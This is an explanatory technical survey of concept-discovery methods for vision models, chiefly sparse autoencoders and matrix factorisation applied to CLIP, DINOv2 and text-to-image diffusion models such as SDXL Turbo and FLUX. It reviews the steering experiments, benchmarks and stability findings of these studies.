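They also tested whether concepts help people predict a classifier's decisions. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's decisions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new photographs. The table shows their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations. The last column gives the best result from six heat-map methods.

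| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT was most useful where the classifier had a bias to discover. In the fox task, people shown its concepts did worse than people given no explanation. That task was about complex failures, which a short list of typical concepts may not cover.

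Another objection is that NMF builds its dictionary before anyone measures importance, so the classifier's decisions don't affect it. *FACE* (2025) adds the classifier's predictions to the factorisation, so that the reconstructed activations must also lead to the same decisions as the original ones.

### Features in CLIP and DINO

Researchers have trained SAEs inside image generators, and many on image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, which turn pictures into vectors for other systems to use. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured how consistently each CLIP feature responds to a single concept. Its monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured with DINOv2 and weighted by the product of the feature's activations on the two images.

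If two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to a photograph of a ruler, a feature that fires fully for the parrots and not for the ruler scores 0.8. A feature that fires equally for all three scores (0.8 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.27.

In each of the five CLIP layers tested, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units, about 90% of its features scored higher than the units. In a test of the score, 71 people compared pairs of image sets and judged the higher-scoring set more focused 79% of the time. They agreed with the score 56% of the time when the two sets scored nearly the same, and 94% of the time when the scores were far apart.

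The gap between features and units is real, but the score probably exaggerates it. The score rescales every unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. An ordinary unit takes many positive and negative values, so after rescaling it has a middling activation for most images, and its score is close to the average similarity of random photographs. It would get a low score even if its strongest responses were all to parrots. A score of 1.00 requires images with nearly identical DINOv2 embeddings, so the best features in the widest dictionaries may respond to near-duplicates. The typical score fell as the dictionary grew beyond four times the layer's width.

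Changing the SAE's features also changed the output of LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. The researchers attached the SAE to LLaVA, showed it a blank white picture and asked for a love poem. As they strengthened a "pencil" feature, the poem shifted towards pencils until it mentioned nothing else. When they pushed a "knife" feature below zero, LLaVA's description of a cutting board left out the knives but still mentioned the strawberries.

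*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found features in DINOv2 for the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and barbers but not their customers. The main attraction of working without labels is finding concepts like these, which are unlikely to be on a list of concepts to test.

People usually name such features from their top images, which can be misleading, as it can for units. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two features with nearly identical top images, one for whether a pattern is present and the other for how dense it is. They gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar photographs would activate it more. For DINOv3 features on a set of bird photographs, the model was right 62.8% of the time with a written description and 66.3% with the top images, where guessing would give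 50%. Adding images that barely activate the feature raised accuracy to 73.0%, and adding pictures reconstructed after changing the feature raised it to 74.8%. The test pairs were deliberately hard, but the result means that a feature's name often describes only roughly what the feature distinguishes.

### Different features from the same data

If an SAE's dictionary were the network's own list of concepts, training a second SAE on the same activations should produce the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired features across the SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner,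 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42% of them. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so any single run misses some interpretable features.

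SAEs trained on vision models also learn different features from one run to the next. Fel and colleagues trained SAEs four times on DINOv2 and measured the average cosine similarity between matched features. It was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.71 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable in language models, so the version that reconstructs better seems to be less repeatable in both fields. Fel and colleagues suggest that a score near 0.5 means about half of the concepts survive a new run and half are new, but the average would be the same if every feature had a moderately similar match.

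SAEs agree more closely on features when trained on more data, but the improvement is slow. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for language models with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). For one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference's rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although the reconstruction was already close to the reference's. They also proved that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if training finds the best solution and only one set of features achieves it. The second condition can fail, as the striped-fur example shows.

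Work by Gerasimov and others, described by Ghosh and colleagues, suggests a less pessimistic reading. The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they lay in small subspaces that did recur between runs. Two SAEs might both find the plane in which dog faces vary but use different pairs of vectors to describe it. On this view, the subspace is a property of the network, but the individual features depend partly on the SAE. SAEs could then show that a layer contains information about dog faces, but not how many dog-face concepts it has.

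### Splitting, absorption and dead features

The number of concepts also depends on the size of the dictionary, and no size is obviously right. Paulo and Belrose explain that a single feature in a small SAE can become several more specific features in a larger one, an effect called splitting. Other researchers have trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first and broken its features down further.

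Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe a language-model SAE with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general feature may not fire on "lion", because the specific feature's vector already contains that information and training favours using one feature over two. The same pressure applies to images, so a "dog" feature could fire for every breed except dalmatians because a "dalmatian" feature covers them, and its top images would not reveal this exception.

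The measurements of absorption come from language models. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not reliably reduce absorption, and SAEs trained on less data often had less of it than the reference SAE, which was trained on 500 million tokens. Paulo and Belrose saw no sign of absorption in their SAEs, so it probably doesn't explain why their runs gave different results.

A dead feature is one that stops activating during training, which wastes part of the dictionary. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on language models, up to 90% of features died without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Fel and colleagues trained much smaller dictionaries for DINOv2, and their standard SAEs with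 2,000 features had no dead features.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Any concept in the reconstruction error is missing from the dictionary. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer of GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A common measure compares this damage with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero, and by that measure the same SAE recovered 98.2% of performance. The 98.2% looks much better than the 10% only because zeroing the layer does so much damage.

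The CLIP SAEs with 20 active features explained 66.8% of the variance in the activations. With one active feature, the dictionary was more monosemantic but explained only 31.3%, and with 50 it explained 74.9%. Fel and colleagues' TopK SAE explained 89.5% for DINOv2. These figures don't show whether the unexplained variance affects anything the encoder does.

A perfect reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate vector for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature but reveal nothing about the layer's structure.

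### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEs reconstruct activations better than older methods at the same sparsity, but they are not always better at finding concepts. Fel and colleagues tested this with twelve sets of collages. Each set had its own collection of 9 to 20 objects, such as different gems, and each collage showed four of them. They passed the collages through an image encoder and gave each method as many dictionary vectors as there were objects in the collection. For each object, they took the single feature that best indicated whether the object was present, and scored the method on how accurate those features were.

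| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TopK SAE | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Semi-NMF, a version of NMF that accepts negative activations, beat the standard SAEs on all four encoders, and even PCA beat them on the ResNet. The differences are small, and none of these methods did well. With 20 objects and four in each picture, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time. The test also doesn't let SAEs use a large dictionary, which is supposed to be their strength. Even so, their better reconstruction of natural images did not help them recover known objects in this test.

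Semi-NMF was also far more stable than the TopK SAE on DINOv2 (a similarity of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54), but it explained only 67% of the variance. Factorisation may therefore be better for a repeatable summary of one class, while an SAE is more suitable for a detailed search through a large dataset.

### Building the dictionary from real activations

The archetypal SAE in the last row of the table is Fel and colleagues' answer to instability. A standard SAE can place its dictionary vectors anywhere in activation space, including in directions that no picture produces. An archetypal SAE has to build each vector as a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first use K-means to reduce them to 32,000 centres. The relaxed version, RA-SAE, also allows a small deviation:

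D = WC + Λ

Here D is the dictionary, C contains the centres, and each row of W holds non-negative weights that sum to 1. Λ is a deviation with a fixed limit on its size. If two centres are (4, 0) and (0, 4), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the dictionary vector (3, 1). No weights could give (−3, 1), but Λ could shift the dictionary vector slightly.

On DINOv2, RA-SAE raised the similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, almost as much as the TopK SAE. So an SAE can be stable across runs and still reconstruct activations well.

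However, some of the improvement may come from a common starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, W is initialised so that each dictionary vector equals one of the centres, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suspect a similar effect in another study, where features seemed to match across neighbouring layers of a language model, but all the SAEs had started from the same random seed. Starting W from different random weights would show how much of the stability comes from the constraint.

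A stable method can still return the same wrong dictionary every time, so Fel and colleagues also checked whether the dictionaries contain directions that a classifier certainly uses. These directions are the weights that its final layer applies for each class. For each class, they found the dictionary vector most similar to the weights, then averaged the similarities across classes. With 32,000 vectors, the average on a ResNet was 0.31 for a TopK SAE and 0.62 for RA-SAE. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the averages were 0.17 and 0.56 respectively.

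This is the most direct evidence that the constraint brings the dictionary closer to the network's own directions, but the test favours RA-SAE. Late layers tend to group pictures of the same class together, so some of the K-means centres probably lie close to class averages, which resemble the class weights. The collage test is more independent because its objects were not the classes of a final layer, and RA-SAE also had a large lead there.

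### Choosing the concepts in advance

Supervised variants start with a list of known concepts instead of searching for unknown ones. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) give each concept, such as "blond hair", "on horseback" or "holding a gun", its own block of ten numbers. The block has the same learned values for every example with the concept and is zero for all other examples. Training adjusts these values and the decoder to reconstruct the activations. The method needs no encoder or L1 penalty, and the meaning of each block is known in advance.

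They trained it on the text encoder's vectors for about 1,500 Stable Diffusion 3.5 prompts. Swapping the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including combinations missing from the training prompts. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture. Assigning a named concept to a block also doesn't guarantee that the block represents that concept alone. If two listed concepts always occur together in the prompts, the training can divide their shared information between the two blocks in any way that reconstructs the vectors.

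Known and unknown concepts may need different tools. A 2025 paper by Peng and others, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), is titled *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. The features for dog shadows and barbers fit the first half of that advice, because no list of labels would have led anyone to look for them.

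## Sparse autoencoders inside text-to-image diffusion models

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a "striped fur" feature in an image encoder, researchers can check which photographs activate it, but they can't see its effect in a picture because the encoder doesn't generate images. In an image generator, they can add the feature to the activations and look at the resulting picture. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues did this with SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, in *One-Step is Enough* (2024), and found that many features change pictures in ways that match their apparent meaning. Later work extended the method to diffusion transformers, where single features can also steer a picture, though they sometimes change the rest of it too.

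### Training on the updates of four blocks

SDXL Turbo is a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 blocks that read the prompt through cross-attention. Each block takes in a grid of vectors, computes an update for every position, and adds it to the vector already there:

output = input + update

Surkov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the updates that individual blocks make. A block's output also contains what earlier blocks contributed, so features of the output would reveal less about what that block does.

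They chose the blocks by switching off one block's update at a time and comparing the pictures by eye. They kept four: down.2.1, on the path that shrinks the grid; mid.0, where the grid is coarsest; and up.0.0 and up.0.1, on the path that enlarges it again. Switching off down.2.1 or up.0.1 changed the pictures dramatically, while the effects of the other two were more subtle.

The training data came from 1.5 million pictures, each generated from a different image caption in a single denoising step. Each of the four blocks has a 16 by 16 grid of positions, so every picture supplies 256 vectors per block, which gives 384 million vectors for each block. Each block has its own SAE, which treats all positions alike. Each vector has 1,280 numbers, and each dictionary has four times as many features, or 5,120.

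These are TopK SAEs. The first versions kept 10 features active at each position, but the ones that reconstructed the updates best kept 160. That is a lot for a vector of 1,280 numbers and too many to read as a short list of concepts, so the experiments rank the features and use only some of them.

### Adding a feature to part of a picture

To add a feature to a chosen region, Surkov and colleagues draw a mask M over the grid, with 1 at the positions to change and 0 elsewhere. At each position they compute

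new update = old update + α × M × f

where f is the feature's dictionary vector and α is the strength. To give a cat tiger stripes, for example, they masked the whole cat except its ears and added a "tiger texture" feature there. A negative α subtracts the feature instead.

The intervention adds f to the original update instead of replacing the update with the SAE's reconstruction. This preserves anything the SAE fails to reconstruct, so adding f is the only change.

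Later blocks can still spread the change to other positions. To measure this, the researchers strengthened features where they were already active and compared the colour change inside and outside those areas. For features in up.0.1, the average change was 98.9 inside and 34.7 outside, on a scale that runs to 765. For down.2.1 it was 128.9 and 105.6, so changing one of those features altered most of the picture. (The caption of their table gives the two figures in the opposite order, but their text supports this reading.)

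### Why guidance can hide a feature

SDXL Turbo normally runs without classifier-free guidance, but the original SDXL uses it. If c is the prediction with the prompt and u the one without it, the formula can be written as

guided prediction = u + w(c − u)

Suppose that adding a feature shifts a prediction by a small amount d. The effect on the result depends on which of the two predictions the shift applies to:

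- **Both predictions:** (u + d) + w((c + d) − (u + d)) = u + w(c − u) + d. The shift cancels inside the brackets, so guidance doesn't amplify it.
- **Only the prompted prediction:** u + w((c + d) − u) = u + w(c − u) + wd.
- **Added to the prompted prediction and subtracted from the other:** (u − d) + w((c + d) − (u − d)) = u + w(c − u) + (2w − 1)d.

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) uses w = 7.5 to generate images. At that setting, the three results move by d, 7.5d and 14d.

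Surkov and colleagues saw the same pattern with the tiger feature. Adding it only in the prompted pass produced the texture, and adding it there while subtracting it in the unprompted pass worked best. Adding it in both passes had no visible effect, even at twice the strength. The arithmetic is only approximate, because the rest of the network can turn the same added vector into different shifts in the two passes. Still, a feature can look ineffective simply because the experimenter added it in both.

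### From one step to many

The SAEs were trained only on one-step generations from SDXL Turbo, but without further training they also worked when the model took four steps, and in the original SDXL over 20 or 25 steps. Surkov and colleagues found that, across 100 pictures, the SAEs explained a high share of the variance in the updates throughout denoising. Adding features also changed SDXL's pictures in the expected ways.

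This greatly reduces the computation the method needs, since the data can be collected from one-step pictures. However, SDXL Turbo was made by distilling the slower model, which means it was trained to imitate that model. It's therefore less surprising that the two share directions than it would be if they had been trained independently.

### Checking what the features mean

For each feature, Surkov and colleagues took ten pictures at random from the 5% that activated it most, and used CLIP to measure how similar they were to one another. Random pictures scored 0.57 on average, and pictures made from the same prompt scored 0.89. SAE features scored higher than neurons in all four blocks:

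| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The advantage is clear in three blocks and small in mid.0. Like other tests based on top images, this one doesn't cover a feature's weaker responses.

The researchers had GPT-4o caption each feature in down.2.1, whose features have the strongest effects, using pictures that activated the feature to different degrees. The captions included "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". The researchers tested the captions in two ways.

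One test of whether a feature responds when its concept is present used pictures generated from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each feature's caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. Its inactivity in the other 40% could be due to poor captions, pictures that didn't follow the prompt, or features that respond to only some cases of the concept.

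The other test was causal. They gave the model an empty prompt, switched off all the block's other features, and turned on the one under study. The average CLIP similarity to the captions was 0.19 for the resulting pictures, compared with 0.21 for the pictures that activated the feature most and 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o wrote the captions without access to the empty-prompt pictures, so this is good evidence that many features in down.2.1 help produce the visual content that activates them.

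### Moving features from one picture to another

To compare SAE features with other ways of editing, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig". The test is whether moving features from the pig picture can make the bunny more like a pig:

1. Generate both pictures from the same random noise.
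2. Have a segmentation model outline the pig and the bunny.
3. Average each feature's strength inside each outline, and divide by the total strength of all features there.
4. Rank the features by their share in the pig minus their share in the bunny.
5. Generate the bunny picture again, adding the features at the top of the ranking and subtracting those at the bottom.

For example, a "snout" feature that makes up 5% of the total in the pig and 1% in the bunny scores 0.04, so it is a candidate for adding. A "long ears" feature with 0% in the pig and 6% in the bunny scores −0.06, so it is a candidate for subtracting.

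The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit, including changes to objects, poses, colours, materials, backgrounds and styles. The researchers took the first 50 examples of each kind and kept those where both pictures matched their prompts and the outlines were correct, which left 20 to 47 per kind. The results therefore apply to cases where the image model and the segmentation model had both succeeded.

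They measured an edit's success by the CLIP similarity between the edited picture and the new prompt, and its side effects by LPIPS, an estimate of how different two pictures look to people. A better method reaches a higher similarity for the same amount of change. They compared SAE features with two alternatives. One ranked and moved neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The other, activation steering, used no dictionary and simply added the pig's entire update and subtracted the bunny's.

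SAE features did better than both alternatives for every kind of edit except deleting objects. To delete an object, the researchers subtracted its features inside its outline and added features from the background. When this failed, the object had often moved to another part of the picture, probably because the prompt still mentioned the object and the edit only affected its original position.

Surkov and colleagues also call the plain steering method "highly effective". As they moved more features at normal strength, the SAE edit became more like plain steering, until the only difference was the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE's advantage is therefore that it can move part of the difference between two pictures and leave the rest. If the whole difference is wanted, subtracting one set of activations from another may be enough.

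RIEBench is also a weak test of individual features. Some edits changed 160 features at once, and the method selected them using an image that already contained the pig. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether someone could find a single "pig" feature in the dictionary and use it alone.

### Composition, detail and style

The four blocks have different roles. Users of SDXL already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block. Surkov and colleagues tested this by switching off whole blocks and by examining the most active features in a picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue:

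| Block | Effect of switching off the block | What some of its features respond to |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Changes the size, orientation and framing of objects | Strings of lights, the tuxedo, people in the background |
| mid.0 | Subtle and hard to describe | The left side of a face, the border of the picture |
| up.0.0 | Removes local details but keeps the composition | Buttons, collars, party decorations |
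| up.0.1 | Removes most colours and textures | Shadows, animal hair, glowing lights |

Weakening a feature in down.2.1 could remove the lights or change the type of suit. Features in up.0.1 changed surfaces where they were applied and left the rest of the picture mostly unchanged, so the researchers could make several edits in a row. With an empty prompt, these features produced pictures that looked like plain textures. The pictures' CLIP similarity to the word "texture" was slightly higher than that of real texture photographs (0.20 compared with 0.18).

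Features in up.0.0 seem to depend more on context: they worked well for local details, but only where the surrounding picture was suitable, much as a GAN's door units can produce a door on a wall but not in the sky. The role of mid.0 remains unclear, because its features often respond to recognisable things, but changing those features has little effect.

RIEBench partly confirms these roles. Most of the features selected for changes to colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, and most of those for other edits came from up.0.0. Few came from down.2.1, although its features had strong effects when the researchers changed them by hand. The two pictures in each example start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so they often share a composition. The ranking selects differences, so it would miss features that both pictures have in common.

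### FLUX and the problem of dead features

FLUX.1 is a diffusion transformer with 12 billion weights. Its 57 blocks all work at the same resolution, so its shape doesn't suggest where to look, as a U-Net's does. The first 19 blocks process the image and the text in separate streams. Surkov and colleagues trained an SAE on the update that layer 18, the last of these 19 (numbering starts at 0), makes to the image stream. They chose this layer because its activations were unusually large and switching it off had a strong effect. For training, they used images that FLUX.1 schnell, the fast version, generated in one step, and sampled 10% of the positions in each. The resulting 12,288 features also worked in schnell with four steps and in the slower FLUX.1 dev with 25.

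*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the choice of layer. Removing layer 18's update at all 4,096 positions produced pictures that no longer showed the requested hair type, facial expression or season. So later layers can't supply these attributes by themselves, though other layers may be just as necessary.

They also found that the size of an activation alone is a poor guide to its importance. A few positions had activations 120 to 160 times as large as the median, but removing the largest 1% made no visible difference. An SAE trained to minimise squared error would use much of its capacity on such positions, although the picture doesn't depend on them.

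Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, encountered a similar problem when they trained SAEs on FLUX's residual stream, the running total of all updates up to a layer. With ordinary training, more than 99% of the features were dead, even though the SAE explained over 60% of the variance. Most of the variance in FLUX lies in a few dozen directions, and the SAE had mostly learned to describe those.

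If activations vary by about 100 in one direction and by about 1 in another, a 10% error in the first direction adds 10² = 100 to the squared error, while ignoring the second completely adds only 1. The SAE will keep refining the first. Whitening divides the activations in each direction by their typical variation, which changes the two errors to 0.01 and 1 and makes the second direction worth learning. With whitening, fewer than 30% of the features were dead.

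To test how interpretable the features were, Shabalin and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what activated each one and then decide which new pictures fitted the description. SAE features generally scored higher than neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. Another method, ITDA, which builds its dictionary from actual activations, scored about the same as the SAE, but its features tended to represent colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's more often represented objects such as hats and faces. The score doesn't capture this difference, which matters a lot for adding objects to an image.

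Shabalin and colleagues found that steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. An "anime style" feature changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at every denoising step caused visible flaws, so their examples were steered during the first five of seven steps. Subtracting a feature removed only small details. These limits may be partly due to the choice of layer, since they added the feature at the layer where they had trained the SAE. Surkov and colleagues added it at layer 18 and every layer after it, which gives later layers less opportunity to undo the change.

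This kind of decomposition also works on other diffusion transformers. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE for each of PixArt's 28 layers, with an adjustment for the denoising step. On new images, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original activations. An ordinary SAE trained on the same sample of positions reached 0.962, so most of this accuracy did not depend on the adjustment.

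### Finding a feature from a phrase

RIEBench needs a picture of the desired result to choose features. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead start from a phrase such as "red dress" and look for one feature that produces it. They trained 150 SAEs, each with 18,432 features, on the residual streams of two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The SAEs cover five layers, three architectures and five ways of preparing the data.

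A feature's dictionary vector is a direction in the generator's activation space, so it can't be compared directly with a phrase. D-Scope connects the two through pictures:

1. Run 10,000 generated pictures through the SAE. For each feature, find the 64 pictures that activate it most and cut out the patch around the strongest position in each.
2. Convert the patches to vectors with SigLIP 2, a network that matches images with text, and average them, giving more weight to stronger activations.
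3. Convert the phrase to a vector with SigLIP 2 and select the feature whose average is closest.
4. Outline the dress in the original picture, then generate the picture again while adding the feature's dictionary vector inside the outline.

The search leaves out features that activate in fewer than 64 of the pictures.

Searching with a phrase like "red dress" can select a feature for dresses in general, which is useless if the picture already has a dress. D-Scope therefore has a contrastive version that subtracts the vector for "dress" before searching. Suppose the phrase vectors have two components, one for dresses and one for redness, with "red dress" at (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" at (1, 0). The direct search gives a dress feature at (1, 0) a score of 0.8 and a red feature at (0, 1) a score of 0.6, so it selects the dress feature. After subtraction, the query is (−0.2, 0.6), so the search selects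 the red feature, which scores 0.6 while the dress feature scores −0.2.

### How well one feature steers

Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 cases, with ten prompts for each of 100 target concepts. Half the prompts left the property open, and half specified a conflicting one, such as a green dress when the target was red. The main score is how much the edit increases the similarity between the outlined region and the phrase, as measured by SigLIP 2. As a reference, they used a "dense" direction, the difference between activations for the original prompt and a prompt describing the desired result. This is close to the plain steering in RIEBench and requires generating the desired picture first.

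The table gives the average increase in similarity, multiplied by 1,000. The figures for single features are averages over 15 SAEs. SANA-Sprint was distilled from SANA, a slower model, and the researchers reused SANA-Sprint's SAEs on SANA.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, direct search | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| One feature, contrastive search | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
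| Dense direction | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
| Writing the change into the prompt | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |

With contrastive search, a single feature achieved 79%, 69% and 82% of the dense direction's gain, and the best SAEs reached 86%, 78% and 86%. These are strong results for one vector chosen without seeing the desired picture, and the experiment tests individual features much more directly than RIEBench does. The SANA results also show that features carry over to a slower relative of the model, as they did for SDXL and FLUX.

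The scores are still biased upward. For every case, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and reported the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score, after also using SigLIP 2 to choose the feature. Picking the best of ten attempts can produce a gain even for a mediocre direction. The comparison does not include randomly chosen features, which would show how large that gain is.

A single feature was not consistently more precise than the dense direction either. Xu and colleagues measured how much the picture changed outside the outlined region. With contrastive search, all 15 SAEs changed the surroundings more than the dense direction did in SANA-Sprint and SANA, but less in Nitro-1-PixArt. A feature's top patches show what activates it, but adding its dictionary vector to the picture can have other effects.

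Changing colours and textures was easier than changing shapes or states, for example by opening a closed umbrella. The researchers steered only the 15th layer of SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, so another layer might be better for changing shapes and states.

The 150 SAEs also confirm that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful dictionary. One SAE for an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. In every comparison, SAEs used a larger share of their features when their constant term started at the average activation, so that the features only had to describe departures from it. This change also improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons for the two types of SAE that had used few features. TopK SAEs already had over 10,000 searchable features each, and adding more did not reliably help.

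Even a well-chosen feature has one fixed direction, which may be too simple for gradual changes. Butt and colleagues used FLUX to generate straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and found that the activations followed a curve. Moving along a fixed direction tended to leave the hair straight and then suddenly make it curly, while a fitted curve passed through the intermediate stages. The changes in activations predicted by the curve had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to the real changes, compared with 0.20 for the straight line. The study tested directions fitted to prompts, not SAE features. An SAE with separate features for wavy and curly hair might follow the curve by decreasing one as the other increases, but an edit that uses only one feature can't.

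## How concepts change as a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model runs the same network at every denoising step, on inputs that range from pure noise to an almost finished picture. A feature found at one step is a direction in a layer's activation space. The same direction exists at every other step, but it may represent a different concept there, or adding it to the activations may have no effect.

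*TA-SAE* (2026) describes two ways this can mislead users of an SAE. In temporal absorption, a feature changes its meaning between steps, as when a feature for a dog's outline later responds to fur. In temporal splitting, different features represent the same concept at different steps. Both can happen while the SAE reconstructs the activations well. The one-step SAEs for SDXL Turbo also explained most of the variance over many steps of SDXL, but that doesn't prove their features kept their meanings.

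### A separate dictionary for each stage

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 50 denoising steps. They trained the SAEs on the updates from three blocks in and next to the U-Net's bottleneck. Each SAE has 5,120 features, with 10 or 20 active at each position. Training one SAE takes only 20 minutes to an hour on a single GPU, but covering just three steps, three blocks and two passes (prompted and unprompted) requires 18 SAEs.

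To label the features, they used an automatic form of network dissection:

1. Generate pictures from 40,000 new prompts and record every feature's activation map.
2. Have an image tagger list the objects in each finished picture, an object detector find them and a segmentation model outline them.
3. Rescale each activation map to run from 0 to 1, and mark the positions above 0.1.
4. Give the feature an object's name if the marked positions and the object's outline have an IoU above 0.5.

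The cut-off of 0.5 isn't comparable to the 0.04 in network dissection, because network dissection marks only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, while this method can mark a whole object.

The outlines come from the finished picture, even for features recorded at the first step. A first-step feature labelled "dog" was therefore active where dogs later appear. It can't be detecting a dog, because the input at that step is noise.

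### Predicting the layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues used these labels to predict where the objects in a prompt would appear. They converted the labels of the strongest features at each position into a word vector, then marked the positions whose vectors were closest to a noun such as "church". At the first step, the model's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable, but on 5,000 new prompts, predictions from the bottleneck at that step had an average IoU of about 0.26 with the objects' outlines in the finished pictures.

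The DDIM sampler used here normally adds no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the whole picture, and information about the layout must be present in some form from the start. The finding is that a middle layer already represents part of the layout in a form that simple labels can recover. It is harder to judge how much of the layout is represented there, because always guessing the centre of the picture would also overlap with many objects. The bottleneck's 8 by 8 grid also limits the score.

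Accuracy levelled off by the middle step, which suggests the layout was mostly settled by then, but the features continued to become more specific. In one picture, the predicted region for "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last step, probably because those positions now had features of their own. Across the dictionary, the names attached to a single feature became more alike from the first step to the last.

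### Moving objects and changing style

To test what the features cause, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. They edited the bottleneck's update at each position:

- **Inside the chosen quarter:** new update = old update + β × (sum of the object's feature vectors)
- **Elsewhere:** new update = old update − (sum of the object's feature vectors)

The strength β also depends on how active the features are at that position. To edit style, they added a single feature, such as one for cartoons, at every position. They made these edits during the first 40% of denoising, the next 40% or the last 20%.

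| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Picture closer to the chosen style | Change to the picture from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

By chance, the object would land in the chosen quarter 25% of the time, so late edits had no effect on position and middle edits had little. In one middle-stage edit, a teacup in the chosen quarter turned into a book while the large book stayed where it was. For style edits, any increase in CLIP similarity to the style counted as a success, so even arbitrary changes might succeed about half the time. The average increase was 0.021 for middle edits, 0.007 for early ones and 0.006 for late ones. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and late ones changed only fine texture.

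The comparison of positions used unequal edit strengths, with β set to 4,000 for early edits and 400 for middle ones. But the middle edits already distorted the picture at 400, so stronger ones would probably have caused more damage without moving the object.

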